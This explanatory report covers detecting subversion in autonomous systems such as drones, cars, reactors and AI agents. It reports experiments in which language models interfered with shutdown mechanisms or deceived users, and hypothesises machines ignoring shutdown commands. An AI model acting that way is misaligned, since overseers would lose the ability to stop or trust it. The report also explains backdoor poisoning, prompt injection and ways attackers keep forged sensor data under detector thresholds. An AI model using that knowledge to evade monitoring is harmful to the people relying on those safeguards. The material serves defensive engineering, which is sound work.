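# Detecting and isolating subversion in intelligent autonomous systems

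## What it means for an autonomous system to be subverted

An intelligent autonomous system is a machine or program that decides what to do with little or no human involvement. Driverless cars and drones are familiar examples, but the controller of a chemical plant or a software agent that reads email and books travel can also be one. Subversion is a deliberate, unauthorised change that makes such a system serve someone else's ends. A subverted system may go on driving, flying or answering email, which is a large part of why subversion is hard to detect.

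Control engineers have long studied how to find faults in machines, and security researchers how to keep intruders out of computers. The two groups worked separately at first but have since converged. The fault-detection committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) now lists cyber-attacks alongside ordinary faults in its scope.

### The parts, and one decision that passed through them

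*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, describes the same chain of steps for all three: perception, localization (working out where the vehicle is), prediction, planning and control.

The chain starts with sensors, such as cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Learned models, which are programs trained on data, identify objects such as lorries and cyclists in the raw readings. A planner then chooses a manoeuvre. Ordinary software, which programmers write by hand, connects these stages and enforces fixed rules. A network carries the messages, and actuators carry out the physical actions. *A Modular Architecture Design for Autonomous Driving Racing in Controlled Environments* (2025) describes a car whose actuators are the throttle, steering and brakes, and whose network uses the Controller Area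 Network protocol, a standard way for a vehicle's components to exchange messages.

Other systems fill these roles with different parts. In a software agent, web pages and messages serve as the sensors, a language model as the planner, and commands to other programs as the actuators. In a plant, the network may be the most exposed part. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a control station that sends commands to distant machinery and receives measurements back, with an attacker who can alter the traffic in both directions.

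A fatal crash in 2018 shows how much can go wrong between a car's sensors and its brakes. On 18 March, an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

The car carried radar, lidar and a camera, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, and the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The perception software then misclassified her, first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each change affected the prediction of her path, and investigators said the system "was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object" (quoted in Streetsblog, 2019). Without a correct path, the planner had no basis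 for braking for her. The car was slowing slightly only because its route had a right turn ahead.

The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had designed it not to use emergency braking when braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it, and to leave such situations to the human operator. The operator had been looking down, towards her phone, until about a second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

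Someone who saw only that the car failed to brake could not tell which stage of the chain was at fault. For this reason, *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) divides the car into more layers than usual. It separates data fusion, which merges sensor readings into one picture, from perception, because corrupted fusion can distort every later decision even when each sensor is sound.

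### Six words and a water tank

The field's vocabulary is easier to learn from a simpler system than a car, such as a tank whose controller shuts off the inflow when a float gauge reads 2.00 metres. The tank's rim is at 2.04 metres. Scale builds up on the float, which sinks a little, and the gauge starts to read 5 centimetres low.

The scale is the **fault**, a defect or abnormal condition in a component. The resulting **error** is the wrong number in the controller's memory, 1.90 metres when the water is at 1.95. If the controller keeps filling until the tank overflows, that is a **failure**, because the system no longer delivers the service its owners want. A fault need not cause a failure. If the tank never goes above half full, it won't overflow even though the number is wrong every day. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues),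 the standard reference for this chain, calls a fault dormant until it produces an error and notes that many errors never reach the outside of the system.

Suppose the controller also meters the water going in and out, so it can calculate what the level should be. **Detection** means establishing that something is wrong. Here it happens when the gauge reading and the calculated level differ by more than a set margin (engineers call the difference a residual). Either the gauge or a flow meter could be at fault. **Isolation** means establishing which component it is. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank agrees with the flow meters, which points to the gauge. The last step is **identification**, which in IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* means determining the size of the fault and how it behaves over time. The log shows that the gap grew from zero to 5 centimetres over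 three weeks, as it would if scale were building up. A sudden jump of 5 centimetres at three in the morning would suggest a different cause.

Terminology varies a good deal. IFAC uses "failure" only for a permanent interruption and calls an intermittent one a "malfunction". Avižienis and colleagues sometimes write that a fault has been "isolated" when they mean that it has been cut off from the rest of the system. This report uses "containment" for that, because finding the bad component and disconnecting it are separate jobs, and an engineer can do either without the other.

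### False alarms and missed faults

How large should the margin be? Ripples and meter noise keep gauge and calculation from ever agreeing exactly. Say that in a healthy tank the difference follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and that the scaled float shifts the whole curve to 5 centimetres. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of real faults that it flags. Both follow from the margin:

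| Alarm if the gauge reads low by more than | False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms per day, at one check a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 15.9% | 93.3% | about 230 |
| 3 cm | 6.7% | 84.1% | about 96 |
| 5 cm | 0.6% | 50.0% | about 9 |

An operator who gets 230 false alarms a day will stop reading them, so the engineer is under constant pressure to widen the margin. A wider margin causes fewer false alarms but lets more real faults go undetected. To improve both rates at once, the engineer needs better information. With half the noise, a 3-centimetre margin would give a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 97.7%.

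Tsai and colleagues write the same rule in general form for a car. A function f(s, M) scores, from 0 to 1, how far a sample of behaviour s departs from a stored model M of normal driving, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold T. M is hard to specify because normal driving in city traffic, unlike the normal behaviour of a tank, does not fit in two lines of arithmetic. They warn that an inaccurate model can produce many false alarms or many misses.

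### Subversion, sabotage, accident and bad design

The tank case was an accident. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with advanced AI models, gives the clearest recent account of the deliberate cases. It defines an AI system as having integrity when nobody has modified it secretly or without authority in ways that could compromise its behaviour. It divides attacks on integrity into model sabotage, which makes the model less intelligent, less reliable or slower, and model subversion, in which the attacker plants behaviour that leads the model itself to advance the attacker's interests.

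The same distinction applies to the rest of the system. Jamming a drone's radio link so that it flies badly is sabotage, while feeding it false positions so that it lands in the wrong yard is subversion.

Banerjee and Aarne judge sabotage easier to detect than subversion, because lost performance shows up in monitoring and benchmarks. They think some subversion is also easy to detect, such as a constant political slant, which anyone can find by asking the model enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to detect because the hidden behaviour appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. Their example is a military drone that works normally until it identifies a particular visual marker on the battlefield, and then malfunctions or fails to engage the target. This counts as subversion rather than sabotage, even though the drone looks broken, because the malfunction is selective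 and protects whoever carries the marker.

Poor design is the remaining category, and the easiest to confuse with an attack. Avižienis and colleagues divide faults that people introduce without malice into mistakes, which are unintended, and bad decisions, which people make deliberately without realising they will cause harm. The Tempe crash falls largely under bad decisions. The NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor, but found that Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It also said that the "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as WNYC reported.

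Suppose instead that an intruder had secretly disabled the same braking functions. The car would have driven in exactly the same way. Subversion differs from bad design in who made the change, with what authority and to what end, and none of that is visible in the car's behaviour. Detection can establish that something is wrong, but showing that it was an attack takes other evidence.

The categories also overlap. An attack from outside usually needs a vulnerability to exploit, and Avižienis and colleagues observe that this is typically a software flaw that a programmer introduced by accident.

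### Why a subverted system is harder to catch than a broken one

*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faults, which typically come from natural failure or wear, from integrity attacks, which falsify a system's data and are designed to get past fault detectors. For example, scale builds up on a float sensor regardless of where the engineer set the detector's margin, but an attacker can find out the margin and falsify readings to stay within it.

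A detection rate measured on accidental faults cannot be assumed to hold for attackers. If a detector catches 93% of scaled floats, an attacker who knows the test will pick a case from the other 7%. In the tank, someone who controls both the gauge signal and the flow-meter signals can make them agree on a false level, and the comparison then finds nothing at any margin. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows more generally that an attack by someone with complete knowledge of the system escapes every monitor if the measurements it produces match some normal operating condition.

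An attacker with complete knowledge of the system is a worst case. To stay hidden, an attacker has to learn how the system behaves and avoid any action that would reveal the attack. The reading from the pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank would still not match the forged level unless the attacker had tampered with that sensor too. Much of the work on detection involves adding evidence of this sort, which an attacker either doesn't know about or can't alter.

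Developers look for subversion in learned models by testing them before release, and a backdoor passes these tests by staying inactive. In the older vocabulary, it is a dormant fault, except that the attacker has chosen the input that activates it. Inspecting the program helps less than it does with ordinary software, where a malicious line is there for a reviewer or security tool to find. Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned training data can bias a model's behaviour without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system.

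Ordinary faults can also be hard to diagnose. Avižienis and colleagues say that most faults left in large, complex software depend on rare combinations of conditions and are hard to reproduce. Faults and attacks can also occur together. Li and colleagues argue that their effects blend in the usual view of a control loop, so each makes the other harder to detect, but that a different mathematical view can separate them. Xue and colleagues warn that mistaking an attack for a fault, or the reverse, can lead to a repair that makes the damage worse. An engineer who recalibrates a gauge to match a forged signal is helping the attacker.

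### Atkinson's questions

David Atkinson, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, set out much of this agenda before most of the evidence existed. In *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* (2015), he argued that autonomy brings fault modes, or ways of going wrong, that other automation does not have. An autonomous system doesn't have the time or computing power to examine every possible course of action, so it has to settle for a good enough answer based on limited information. Atkinson conjectured that this shortage of computing resources is a main source of the new faults. If so, an attacker might cause them deliberately, for instance by diverting the system's attention from what matters.

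Atkinson offered a conjecture, with no experiments. He says the paper grew out of "a bit of fun" with fictional robots that run amok, such as HAL 9000, and he admits that the analogy with human mental illness has limits. The questions at the end of the paper have held up better than the analogy. He asked which fault modes an attacker can induce and in what circumstances, and how anyone can detect that an autonomous system has been subverted or is being subverted. Under the heading "Isolation" he asked what fail-safe (entering a safe state after a fault, usually by stopping) and fail-operational (continuing to perform the essential function) mean for such a system. That question is hard to answer for a drone, which cannot simply stop in mid-air. He also asked what causes the visible symptoms, how to repair them, and what happens to people's trust and reliance when an autonomous system deceives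 them.

His first question now has at least a partial answer, since Banerjee and Aarne describe basic backdoors as already technically feasible. His other questions are still unanswered.

In principle, detecting and isolating subversion follows a fixed order. During design, engineers list the ways the system can go wrong and choose monitors to detect them. When a monitor raises an alarm, they look for the faulty component, decide whether the system should stop or continue, contain whatever has spread, and establish the cause. In practice, the order varies. A car travelling at 45 miles per hour may have to brake before anyone knows which component is giving false data, and investigators can establish the cause only if someone arranged, long before the alarm, to keep the records they need.

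## Listing the ways the system can fail or be subverted

Each entry in a list of fault modes names a component, a way it can go wrong and the symptom that would follow. Engineers use this list to choose their monitors, so a fault mode missing from it will probably have no monitor.

### Working through the system

One way to write the list is to go through the system a step at a time. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, set out such a method for people and machines that share decisions. The analyst draws a diagram of who does what and in what order, then marks each point where information passes between person and machine. At every such point the analyst asks the same questions about the machine's output:

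- How often is it acceptable?
- Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same output?
- How much does a small change in the input alter it?
- How does the machine handle uncertain inputs, and does it report its own uncertainty?
- Does performance fall off gradually at the edge of the conditions it was designed for?

The worked example is an imaginary airport where an AI recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. One fault mode is a recommendation that keeps changing. Another is a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. The analyst uses the diagram to trace this second fault back to its causes and forward to its effects. One possible cause is traffic data unlike anything the AI was designed for. If controllers keep getting confusing advice, they may start to ignore the AI or follow it without understanding it.

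This works well for accidents. Larwood and colleagues leave a set of questions about security for later work, although they point out that attackers exploit the kind of instability the fourth question is about.

### Atkinson's catalogue

Atkinson looked for fault modes that exist only because a machine makes its own decisions, leaving aside ordinary software bugs. He suspected these fault modes come mainly from limited time and computing power. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a trillion twelve-step plans, far too many to examine.

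Because computing time is limited, designers build shortcuts into the planner. It searches only a limited distance ahead, checks for conflicts only where they are likely, and gives processor time to whatever looks urgent. Each shortcut ignores something, and a fault occurs when what it ignores matters. An attacker who understands the shortcut can try to cause such a fault. This explains faults in planning better than faults in learning, since a machine with unlimited computing time would still learn the wrong thing from wrong examples.

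Atkinson sorts the fault modes by function and gives goals the most space. An autonomous system needs some way to notice events and direct its resources to them, and an attacker can abuse this to **divert its attention** from its real job. **Goal conflict** is hard to rule out because no planner can guarantee to find every conflict in a reasonable time. In the type he calls "compromised intent", an explicit goal conflicts with a standing policy. The planner may miss the conflict because its model lacks the relevant interaction or because the chain of consequences is longer than it can search. It may also have a rule that lets an important goal override the policy. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, drops its standing policy of protecting the crew when it conflicts with a secret mission.

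**Indifference** is a milder conflict in which the system drops a goal a person gave it because the goal ranks too low, seems irrelevant or is beyond its abilities. **Self-motivated behaviour** comes from goals the system generates for its own upkeep. This is harmless when a robot vacuum cleaner stops to recharge, but a battlefield robot with a built-in goal of self-preservation might ignore a command to shut down.

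Faults of inference concern how the system weighs evidence. Near the edge of its competence, it may be overconfident in a conclusion and then discard the data that would correct it. It may treat a statement as false because it could not prove it true. It may also trust its own deductions over its sensors, a fault Atkinson calls solipsism.

In planning, a system may break a rule of conduct because it lacks the information needed to apply it. It may also deceive people, and a lie can be hard to tell from a mistake. Several machines together can produce behaviour that none of them shows alone, as cars produce traffic jams, and one faulty or hijacked machine might trigger such behaviour in the others.

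Faults of belief and learning include failing to withdraw a belief after new information contradicts it. The order and frequency of training examples can also skew what a system learns. Atkinson worried in particular that an adversary could argue a system out of its beliefs. Someone who controls what a system believes can also cause any of the goal faults.

### Which of these have happened

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) grades evidence about attacks on AI agents as controlled experiments, unmodified products that show worrying behaviour without proof of malice, confirmed incidents, or hypotheses. Most of Atkinson's catalogue was hypothesis in 2015, though he expected anyone who had worked with AI planners to have encountered compromised intent.

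Researchers have now observed resistance to shutdown in controlled experiments. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models and found that several sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only ten trials, the physical result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

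The cause is in dispute. According to BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained such results better than self-preservation. Schlatter and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions mattered a good deal, but some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even after an explicit instruction not to, which is hard to explain by ambiguity alone. Since the models were trying to finish a task, the behaviour looks closer to Atkinson's goal conflict than to a wish to survive. Whatever the cause, the symptom for the fault list is a stop command that doesn't work.

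*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model.

Outdated beliefs and endless loops are everyday faults in deployed software. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) identifies 34 types of fault in a sample of 385, drawn from 13,602 bug reports and fixes in 40 open-source projects for building AI agents. Agents in such systems can get stuck in reasoning loops or act on outdated information about the files they are working with. But the two most common root causes were data in a format that the next component didn't expect (28.0% of faults) and changes in other software that the agent relied on (21.9%), neither of which involves limited computing time. Atkinson had set bugs like these aside, so the figures don't refute him, but an engineer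 looking at a misbehaving agent should check for these bugs first.

Solipsism is still a hypothesis, and so is indifference in Atkinson's full sense, where a machine weighs a person's goal and decides against it. An agent may instead drop an instruction because the instruction was missing from its context, which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of how agents fail, lists as a separate fault mode. In Matsuoka's worst case, many copies of an agent carry the same dormant instruction, and a single message activates them all. Experiments have demonstrated the parts separately, but he found no public record of the whole sequence up to August 2026.

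### How an attacker can cause a fault

Atkinson imagined an adversary who overloads a machine's attention or wins an argument with it. Most of the methods of subversion researchers have since described are more direct.

False sensor input gives the system a wrong picture of the world while leaving every component intact. Poisoned training data puts a fault into a model before anyone installs it. An attacker with access to the finished model can alter its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Banerjee and Aarne think crude damage of this kind is easy to find, because zeroed weights are visible and random changes make the model measurably worse than its saved earlier versions. They worry more about someone replacing the whole model with a poisoned one.

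In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in an email, web page or document that a software agent mistakes for an instruction. If the agent saves that text, its memory is corrupted, and deleting the original no longer helps.

Matsuoka describes hidden behaviour from any of these sources with one rule. The system behaves maliciously when T(x, e, m, h) = 1 and normally when T(x, e, m, h) = 0. T is the trigger condition, x is the current input, e is the surroundings (such as documents the agent has retrieved), m is stored memory, and h is the state of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and permissions. A backdoor in the weights and a planted line in memory can therefore produce exactly the same actions, although an investigator would need different evidence to find each. Because the trigger can depend on h, testing a model in a chat window can't show that it is safe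 to use in a different harness.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of a model's training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). In the main runs, each model got about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Into each model's training text, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination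 three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor worked if a model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish with it. An attack counted as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on selected examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

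Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues leave open whether making an agent take a harmful action in one particular setting would need more documents. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that models get before release, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne read the study as suggesting that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size, and they may be right, but larger models weren't tested.

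Banerjee and Aarne also report a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety rules.

### Six attack classes for a reactor

Nuclear engineers have made their own list because some small reactors are designed to run remotely with few staff. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, a study from Idaho National Laboratory, names six classes of attack on the machine learning in such a plant: poisoning, trojaning, backdooring, false-positive evasion, inference and adversarial reprogramming. Teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University each subverted a machine-learning system.

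A follow-up, *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense (Final)*, compared two versions of an autonomous controller on a testbed that imitated a reactor's instruments and controls. One version used conventionally built models, and the other used models built by an automated tool. The researchers ran 18 attacks, aimed at the training data, the live process data and the models themselves, and found the two versions about equally resilient. The ratings were qualitative and came from a single testbed, so they may not hold for other plants, but they give a designer no reason to rely on either way of building models for protection.

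### A fault-mode table for an inspection drone

Suppose a drone inspects the pylons of a power line and writes its own reports. A useful table of the ways it can fail or be subverted has to include innocent causes as well as attacks, because nearly every symptom of an attack can also have an innocent cause.

| Fault mode | Symptom | Innocent cause | Evidence that would separate it from an attack | Component to watch |
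|---|---|---|---|---|
| False position | The drone flies 8 metres to one side of its route but reports that it is on course | Satellite signals bounce off the steel pylons | Reflections cause errors near steel. An error that continues smoothly over open fields, and disagrees with the camera and motion sensors, points to a forged signal | Satellite receiver |
| Missed defects | The drone passes cracked insulators as sound on some pylons | Glare in the pictures | Run the saved pictures again with any odd markings covered. Glare still hides the cracks, but a backdoor that needs the marking stops working | Defect-recognition model |
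| Diverted attention | The drone reacts late and skips pylons | Many birds and vehicles near the line | Saved pictures show whether the objects that took up processor time were really there | Planner's task queue |
| Self-motivated return | The drone flies home with half its charge left | Cold weather lowers the battery voltage | Voltage and temperature logs, and the change history of the return setting | Battery monitor and return rule |
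| Outdated belief | The drone won't go near pylon 14 | A crane stood there last month and nobody deleted the no-fly entry | Who made the entry and when, and whether the site diary mentions a crane | Stored map |
| Hijacked report | The report omits a defect that the drone found | After an update, two programs use different names for the same kind of defect | A naming mismatch affects every defect of that kind. Hostile text affects only reports written after the agent read it | Language model that writes the reports |

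A drone that normally turns back at 25% charge turns back one morning at 50%. If the log shows a cold morning and a low voltage, the battery explains the early return. If the voltage was normal and someone changed the return setting from 25% to 50% at 2:10 a.m., the weather is no longer a good explanation, though a technician may have typed the wrong number by mistake.

An engineer can make this comparison only if the drone was already saving its voltage and the history of its settings. Shah and colleagues found that sparse logging often made simple mistakes hard to diagnose. The evidence column therefore also lists the records to keep, and engineers should use it that way before the first flight.

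### What the list leaves out

A table with one fault per row leaves out combinations of faults. Suppose the crane is still standing at pylon 14 and the no-fly entry is correct, but the drone will not approach pylon 15 because its satellite receiver has placed it 8 metres from its true position, just inside the forbidden zone. An engineer who suspects the stored map will check it and find nothing wrong. Six fault modes make 15 possible pairs, which someone could work through in an afternoon, but the 34 types that Shah and colleagues found make 561. Combinations of three faults, or several drones sharing one map, would add more cases.

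Lists also omit failures that nobody had thought of or that did not exist when the list was written. Only twelve months after the first version of its list of ways AI agents fail, Microsoft (2026) had to add seven categories. Its security testers had spent those months attacking deployed agents, and free software for building agents had spread faster than the security community was ready for.

The choice of sources also creates blind spots. Shah and colleagues worked from problems that developers had noticed, reported and fixed. This is a good way to find innocent causes but not subversion, because a successful hidden attack produces no bug report. Of the 145 developers they surveyed, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had met, but some wanted more on coordination faults between agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on a wider base, with 397 failure records from published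 research and 1,196 episodes from the code-sharing site GitHub. This helps it cover problems that researchers have predicted but developers haven't yet met, though not problems that neither group has imagined.

Some monitors don't depend on the list. In the water tank, comparing the gauge with the flow meters would have caught any fault that moved the reading past the margin, even if no engineer had thought of scale on the float.

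## Detecting false sensor readings and control signals

The tank's controller could check its gauge because it also metered the water going in and out. On a moving machine, engineers make the same check with a model that predicts what each sensor should read next. From a drone's position a tenth of a second ago and the command sent to its motors, the model can calculate the small range of places where the drone could be now. A reading outside that range means something is wrong with the sensor, the command, the drone or the model.

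### From a prediction to an alarm

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, set out the standard method. It uses a Kalman filter, a procedure that keeps a running estimate of the machine's state (its position and speed, say) and corrects the estimate with every new reading. The filter and the alarm work in a loop:

1. The model takes the current estimate and the latest command, and predicts the next readings, ŷ.
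2. The sensors deliver the actual readings, y.
3. The monitor calculates the residual, r = y − ŷ, and raises an alarm if rᵀΣ⁻¹r exceeds a threshold.
4. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the new readings.

With several sensors, y, ŷ and r are columns of numbers with one entry per sensor. Σ is the covariance matrix of the residual in a healthy machine, a table of how much each sensor's residual normally varies and how much the residuals vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, scales each residual by its normal spread, so the same error counts for less in a noisy sensor. The raised T turns the column r into a row, which makes the product a single number. That number can show that something is wrong, but finding the faulty component requires looking at the pattern of the separate residuals.

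With one sensor, the formula reduces to r²/σ², where r is the residual and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose σ is 2 metres for the east-west position from a drone's satellite receiver. A false alarm rate of 1% per reading requires a threshold of 2.576 standard deviations, so the alarm sounds when |r| exceeds 5.15 metres. At ten readings a second, a healthy drone produces about six false alarms a minute.

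Suppose a fault or an attack adds a constant 2 metres to every residual. This shifts the bell curve by only one standard deviation, and the test flags about 5.8% of readings. The test also raises six false alarms a minute, which is too many for practical use. To reduce them to one a day, the engineer has to raise the threshold to about 9.7 metres, and the 2-metre bias then goes undetected for half an hour on average.

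### Adding up weak evidence

A single reading says little about a 2-metre bias, but twenty readings that all lean east say a good deal. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ − 1)

Here rₖ is the residual at reading k, and S starts at zero. The 1 is an allowance in metres, set to half the bias the engineer wants to detect. In a healthy drone the residuals average zero, so subtracting the allowance tends to lower the total. With a 2-metre bias, the total grows by about 1 metre per reading until it crosses the threshold, then the alarm sounds and the total resets to zero. A second total with the signs reversed detects a bias to the west. This is the one-number form in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), except that here the residual keeps its sign.

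The table compares the two tests on the same drone.

| Test | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a 2 m bias | Average time to catch a 12 m jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading above 5.15 m | 10 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Single reading above 9.7 m | 1 day | 30 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Cumulative sum above 7 m | 10 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Cumulative sum above 25 m | 1 day | 2.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

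At one false alarm a day, the cumulative sum detects the small bias in seconds instead of half an hour, but it responds more slowly to large faults. The single-reading test usually flags a 12-metre jump on the first reading, while the cumulative sum needs about three. Engineers can run both tests on the same residual if they accept the false alarms from both.

The allowance also makes small biases slow to detect. A bias of half a metre is smaller than the allowance, so the total tends to shrink, and an alarm comes only after about twelve minutes, when chance has pushed the total over the threshold. A smaller allowance would catch such a bias sooner, but it would also let small model errors build up into false alarms. For several sensors, Murguia and Ruths add up z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r instead of the raw residual. In a healthy machine z averages m, the number of measurements, so the allowance has to be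 larger than m or the total will climb without any fault.

Slow drift is harder to catch than a constant bias because the last step in the loop moves the filter's estimate towards each new reading, whether or not the reading is true. If a false position drifts by a centimetre a second, the estimate follows it, and the residual never shows the whole error. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) states that residual detectors for drones respond well to a sudden offset but don't flag slow drift until it has grown large.

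An attacker who knows the threshold can also stay just inside it, as with the tank's margin. Murguia and Ruths calculate how much damage this allows if the attacker also knows the model and the filter and controls every sensor. Against the single-reading test in the example, the attacker could hold the residual at 5.1 metres indefinitely. To avoid an alarm from the cumulative sum, the attacker must keep the residual's long-run average within the allowance of 1 metre, so this test limits the damage even when it never raises an alarm.

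The estimation error can be much larger than the residual because each update moves the filter's estimate slightly in the wrong direction. Murguia and Ruths calculate an upper bound on that error for systems that settle on their own, such as a tank of warm water cooling to room temperature. They show that the error can grow without limit and never trigger an alarm in systems that need constant correction to stay stable, such as a balancing robot.

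### Attacks that leave the residual normal

Three kinds of attack leave the residual looking as it does in normal operation, so the attacker doesn't need to keep it just under the threshold.

In a **replay attack**, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and later plays them back while interfering with the machine. The attacker does not need a model of the machine, but the recording must come from a period when the machine was doing much the same thing as it is during the attack.

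In a **covert attack**, the attacker changes the commands on their way to the machine, calculates what the change will do to the readings, and subtracts that effect before the readings reach the controller. The attacker needs a good model of the machine and access to traffic in both directions.

A **zero-dynamics attack** changes only the commands, in a pattern whose effects never reach the sensors. Suppose tank A drains into tank B, and only B has a gauge. If an attacker adds extra water to A and pumps the resulting extra flow out of B, the gauge stays steady while A fills to the brim.

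Xue and colleagues bring all three under one condition. Leaving noise aside, it amounts to

yₐ = G u

where u is the commands the controller sent, yₐ is the readings it received, and G is the model of how the machine turns commands into readings. In words, the readings are exactly what the model predicts for a machine that is obeying its commands. The residual is the difference between those two things, so it is zero.

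Learned detectors have the same weakness. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors trained to recognise which sequences of sensor data are physically possible. If a car turns left at a junction and an attacker substitutes data for a right turn, the detector does not flag the false data, because both paths are possible. Fang and colleagues add a second check, which predicts what an uncompromised sensor should report on the car's actual path and discards readings that disagree. The prediction starts from earlier readings that passed the checks, so it relies on those readings being sound.

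### Remedies and their costs

Xue and colleagues put a second detector at the machine's end of the network to check whether arriving commands are ones the controller would have sent. Three other approaches are more common.

**Physically different sensors.** A camera or a wheel-speed sensor can check a satellite receiver, as the pressure sensor checked the tank's gauge. Extra sensors add expense, weight and power use, and they can be less independent than they look. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes how spoofing in aviation also corrupted the inertial reference system, the crew's backup. That system tracks an aircraft's motion with accelerometers and gyroscopes, but it also takes periodic updates from GPS, which gave it the same false position.

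A group of drones can have many sensors but no independent check on its position. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated eight drones whose satellite positions drifted together at 20 centimetres a second. (GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar systems.) The drones measured the distances between them, but a shift that moves every drone equally leaves those distances unchanged. The drones ended up about 10 metres off, and no built-in alarm sounded in any of the 20 runs.

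Park and Yoo address this problem by giving some drones a position reference from outside the satellite system, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known positions. When four of the eight drones had such a reference, the method could estimate the true positions of the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres. The simulated camera was accurate to about 6 centimetres, but only while the drone was within about 4 metres of where it was supposed to be, because beyond that the landmarks were out of view.

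A reference that drifts also gives the attacker room. If it can drift at a rate γ, and the attack starts at time tₛ in a flight of length T, the slowest attack the detector can catch is

v* = 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T) + noise

Park and Yoo's measurements give a v* of about 4 centimetres a second when the reference drifts by 1 centimetre a second and the attack starts a quarter of the way through the flight. In their 80-second flights, an attacker who stayed just under that rate could still move the drones by about 2.4 metres.

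A sensor can authenticate its readings by attaching a cryptographic code to each message, which lets the controller reject any message altered in transit. Commands can be authenticated the same way. Each message also needs a counter or time stamp, because a replayed message still has a valid code. Authentication takes computing time, makes messages longer, and requires keys that someone has to distribute, protect and replace. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists lightweight authentication for consumer drones as future work.

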